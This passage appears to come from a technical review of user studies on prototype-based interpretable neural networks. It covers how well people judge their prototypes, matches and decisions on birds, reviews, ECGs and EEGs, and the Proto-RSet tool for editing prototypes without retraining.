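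ProtoTree's low scores probably come from workers' trouble judging whether a photograph contained a given prototype. Confusion about decision trees was not the cause, since workers answered 86.5% of questions about a simple tree correctly.

People still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a network without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

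### Do people see the same resemblance?

Workers also rated how similar the matched regions looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06.

The ProtoPNet result is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither of them significant. The minus signs could mean that people found the network's best matches the least alike, but the paper's conclusion that there was "no significant negative correlation" suggests that a negative value would indicate agreement, perhaps because rank 1 stood for the best match. The p-values (0.49 and 0.12) fit a calculation from only ten points, possibly one for each of a species' ten prototypes. The study therefore fails to show that people agree with ProtoPNet, but it is weak evidence that they disagree.

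Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE covered only two prototype networks and one dataset, asked for fine-grained ratings that people interpret differently, and marked regions with misleading rectangles. Their own study used outlines instead of rectangles, and compared six prototype networks on birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They also included ACE, a method that finds recurring image regions without classifying anything. Online workers took three tests:

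- **Is the prototype clear?** Workers saw prototypes from two methods and chose the one whose marked region showed identifying parts of the subject and nothing else.
- **Is the match clear?** Workers saw two pairs, each with a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph, and chose the pair whose regions were more alike.
- **Is the decision clear?** Workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had predicted.

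In one version of the first two tests, workers could also answer "both" or "none". The table shows how often they accepted each method's prototypes and matches, and how often they guessed the decision correctly.

| Method | Prototype accepted (%) | Match accepted (%) | Decision guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
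| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes were clear, but workers accepted fewer than half of its matches. A clear prototype of a bird's head is little help if the network matches it with something else.

The match percentages are probably somewhat too low, because workers were also told to pick the closer of the two pairs, and some may have passed over a good pair when the other was better. But if workers had always picked exactly one pair, the average would be 50%. It is about 36%, so they must have answered "none" for at least a quarter of the comparisons.

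When workers had to choose one pair, TesNet won 71.9% of its comparisons and ProtoPNet won 64.5%. The other four networks, all newer than ProtoPNet, each won 44% to 52%, so newer designs did not generally produce matches that people found more convincing.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that matches between prototypes and image regions can be poor because classification depends only on which class's prototypes are closest. They trained a TesNet with seven prototypes, one for each animal group, and it reached about 88% accuracy even though its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched.

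### Guessing the decision

Results were much better in the third test, where workers guessed ProtoPNet's prediction correctly 96.0% of the time. But each prototype came with a class number and a relative score, so a worker could find the answer without looking at the pictures by picking the class that appeared most often near the top of the list.

The ProtoConcepts user study supports this reading, since workers who could not see the scores predicted ProtoPNet's choices no better than chance. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people can follow ProtoPNet's sum of scores much better than its pictures.

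ProtoPool scored only 48.8% on the guessing test. Its sum is harder to follow because several species share each prototype, and Davoodi and colleagues listed three classes beside each one. They also found that when ProtoPool kept only its ten strongest prototypes for a bird photograph, just 12% of its predictions stayed the same. Even with 100 of the 202 prototypes, only 39% did. The guessing test left out photographs whose prediction changed when only the top ten were used, so it covers only the cases where a short explanation could work.

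### Matching restaurant reviews

Text should be an easier case because anyone can read a whole prototype. Ming and colleagues tested this with ProSeNet, their network for sequences, which had 80 useful prototypes for classifying restaurant reviews. Online workers read a review and chose which of three prototype sentences expressed the most similar sentiment, or answered "none of the above". One sentence was the network's closest match and the other two were random prototypes.

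The study had 70 questions with about 12 valid responses each, and Ming and colleagues counted the most popular answer as correct. "None of the above" won in 13% of the questions. In 61.8% of the rest, the most popular answer was the prototype the network ranked closest. In the other 38%, people preferred a random prototype. Evidently, people can disagree with the network's matches even when the prototypes are readable.

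Individual workers agreed with the popular answer 66.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the network did. The workers' figure is inflated because each worker's own vote counted towards the popular answer, and because Ming and colleagues discarded responses that scored below 50%.

ProSeNet also lets a user add, rewrite or delete prototypes. The network then trains further with the chosen sentences held fixed. As the encoder changes, the network recalculates each prototype's vector from its sentence, so the displayed sentence always matches the vector in use.

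Ming and colleagues tried this themselves, guided by the workers' answers. When the prototype chosen by the network had lost the vote, they read the reviews closest to it. If these reviews expressed mixed sentiments, they deleted the prototype. If the reviews agreed but the prototype was a poor example of them, they replaced it with one of the reviews. They deleted five prototypes and replaced 13.

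Accuracy on test reviews rose by 0.1 points. In a second round with new responses, the network's match won 68.2% of the questions, up from 61.8%. With about 61 questions, that is a difference of roughly four, which could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that careful edits need not harm accuracy, but weak evidence that they improved the explanations. It does not show whether ordinary users would edit as carefully.

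### What clinicians thought

A clinician may spot a bad example that an online worker would miss. Sethi and colleagues asked a cardiologist and an internist to rate every ProtoECGNet prototype from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's ratings averaged 4.29 for how well the heart recording represented its diagnosis and 4.48 for how clear the signal was. The internist's ratings averaged 3.59 and 4.73.

These ratings are good, but the doctors saw no new patients or predictions, so they could not judge how well the prototypes matched new cases. Because ProtoECGNet's prototypes are all real recordings with the right label, recordings picked at random for each diagnosis might have scored well too. Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations improve clinical decisions.

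In the ProtoSSL paper, Song and colleagues tested the matches by asking seven final-year medical students to rate explanations for 20 heart recordings. The students didn't know which of two networks had produced each explanation. One network had learned its prototypes from unlabelled recordings, and the other directly from the diagnoses.

| | Learned without labels | Learned from diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
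| Prototype is a good example (%) | 91.4 | 66.4 |
| Match is convincing (%) | 82.9 | 67.9 |
| AUROC on the same dataset | 0.881 | 0.900 |

Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so all seven must have preferred the first network on both questions. Yet the second network was more accurate. Training for accuracy may favour prototypes that separate the diagnoses well but that a doctor would not pick as typical. Song and colleagues used only recordings that both networks had classified correctly, so the study can't show whether better examples would help a doctor catch a mistake.

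### Does the prototype help, or the prediction?

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, measured clinical judgement with and without a prototype network's help. An EEG (electroencephalogram) records the brain's electrical activity, and some patterns in it warn of seizures and brain injury. Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, sorted 100 recordings into six categories twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. They were randomly assigned to have help in the first or second session.

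In Barnett and colleagues' 2022 preprint, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% when people used the network, and all eight people improved. They also spent longer on each recording, 32 seconds instead of 25. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole helped, although only eight of the 13 people invited finished both stages, and the study used recordings that experts largely agreed on.

But the screen showed both a similar EEG from the network's prototypes and a bar chart of the predicted probabilities next to each recording, so participants could have improved just by choosing the tallest bar. Agreement between participants also rose, from 47% to 62%, as it would if they were all following the same predictions. They may have spent the extra seconds studying the prototype, or only because there was more on the screen to read. The study would have needed a third condition, with the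 bar chart alone, to isolate the effect of the prototype.

Medical Xpress (2024) reports that participants also did better than people who had used a similar black-box system in a previous study. That comparison can't replace the missing condition, because differences between the two studies' participants, recordings or networks could explain the gap.

### Editing a network in seconds

To correct a bad prototype, a user normally has to ask a machine-learning specialist to retrain the network, and then check whether the problem has gone. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, a tool that avoids this by calculating many networks in advance and letting the user choose from them. These networks are part of the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one.

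The method starts with a trained ProtoPNet and freezes its encoder and prototypes. Only the last-layer weights can change, and each prototype may support only its own class. For 200 species with ten prototypes each, this leaves 2,000 weights instead of 400,000. Let $w^*$ be the weights with the lowest training loss $\ell$, and let $\theta$ be the highest loss the user will accept, usually 10% above the lowest. Near $w^*$ the loss curves upwards like a bowl, so the acceptable weights $w$ are approximately those that satisfy

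$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\ \le\ \theta-\ell(w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. These weights fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per prototype.

To remove prototype $j$, the tool keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. To require the prototype, it searches the ellipsoid for weights with $w_j$ at or above a chosen minimum. Both are standard geometric problems that a computer can solve without retraining the network.

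Suppose there are two prototypes, both with a best weight of 1, and the loss may rise by at most 0.2. Let

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting the first weight to zero and leaving the second alone raises the loss by 0.5, which is too much. But the value of 0.8 means that the two prototypes largely do the same job, so raising the second weight to 1.8 limits the increase to 0.18, which is acceptable. If the 0.8 were zero, the second prototype could not compensate, and the tool would report that the first one can't be removed.

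Across three image datasets and six encoders, Proto-RSet took at most 20 minutes to calculate the set after the initial training. Removing a prototype then took a few seconds at most. Accuracy on test images held up when Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 prototypes at random, and when they required the model to use certain prototypes. But the formal guarantee covers only the loss on the training data.

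### Could people find the faulty prototypes?

In their user study, Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species. They asked online workers to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. The 31 people whose work they accepted removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each in 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing time. The table compares four ways of making the same removals.

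| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 |
| Set them to zero and retrain the last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Proto-RSet is much faster than ProtoPDebug, and ProtoPDebug's results also varied widely between users' edits. Proto-RSet's advantage over retraining the last layer is smaller. The main difference is that this retraining only penalises the weights of removed prototypes, so the network can use them again, whereas Proto-RSet keeps those weights at zero.

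The workers' choices are less reassuring. Each worker removed 81 prototypes on average, but Donnelly and colleagues had found only 27, out of 1,509, that clearly depended on a square. At least 54 of the prototypes each worker removed, on average, were therefore not on that list. The list was strict, so some of them may have depended partly on a square. But the researchers had also rejected 20 other submissions, for missing nearly all of the 27 or for removing more than two prototypes from photographs with no square. The squares were also a bright, artificial fault that the instructions described in advance.

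### What must a user understand to edit correctly?

Before deleting a prototype, a user has to know what it responds to, and the picture may not show this. As with ProtoTree's heat maps, a box drawn around branches can belong to a prototype that depends on the bird, and deleting that prototype would remove sound evidence. A prototype that responds to traces of image compression would look like a normal patch of feathers, so nobody would think to delete it.

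After removing a prototype, the user also has to check which other prototypes the network now relies on more. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. If both depended on the same irrelevant feature, the edit would change the explanation, but the network would still rely on that feature. This is a real risk when the encoder is frozen, because it still extracts the feature, as the stop-sign experiment showed.

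The bird study doesn't rule this out. The photographs used to measure accuracy had no squares, so we might expect a network that had stopped relying on squares to do better on them. Accuracy instead fell by half a point. A more direct test would be to put one species' square on photographs of another species and check whether the prediction changes.

Finally, the user has to know whether to trust the training data. Donnelly and colleagues examined a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes and picked out ten that duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Proto-RSet removed nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. It did not remove the tenth, and when they forced the removal, accuracy fell to 57.9%. To replace it, they later drew 25 new candidate prototypes from the training images. This let them discard all ten, along with nine of the new ones, without losing accuracy.

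The refusal was a useful warning about accuracy, but it did not show that the tenth prototype was medically sound. If photographs of one kind of lesion often include a ruler, a ruler prototype will lower the training loss, so the tool may block its removal. In the bird study, Donnelly and colleagues let the loss rise by 20% instead of 10% because they knew that the training photographs were misleading. A doctor editing a real classifier would first have to discover that its training photographs had such a problem.
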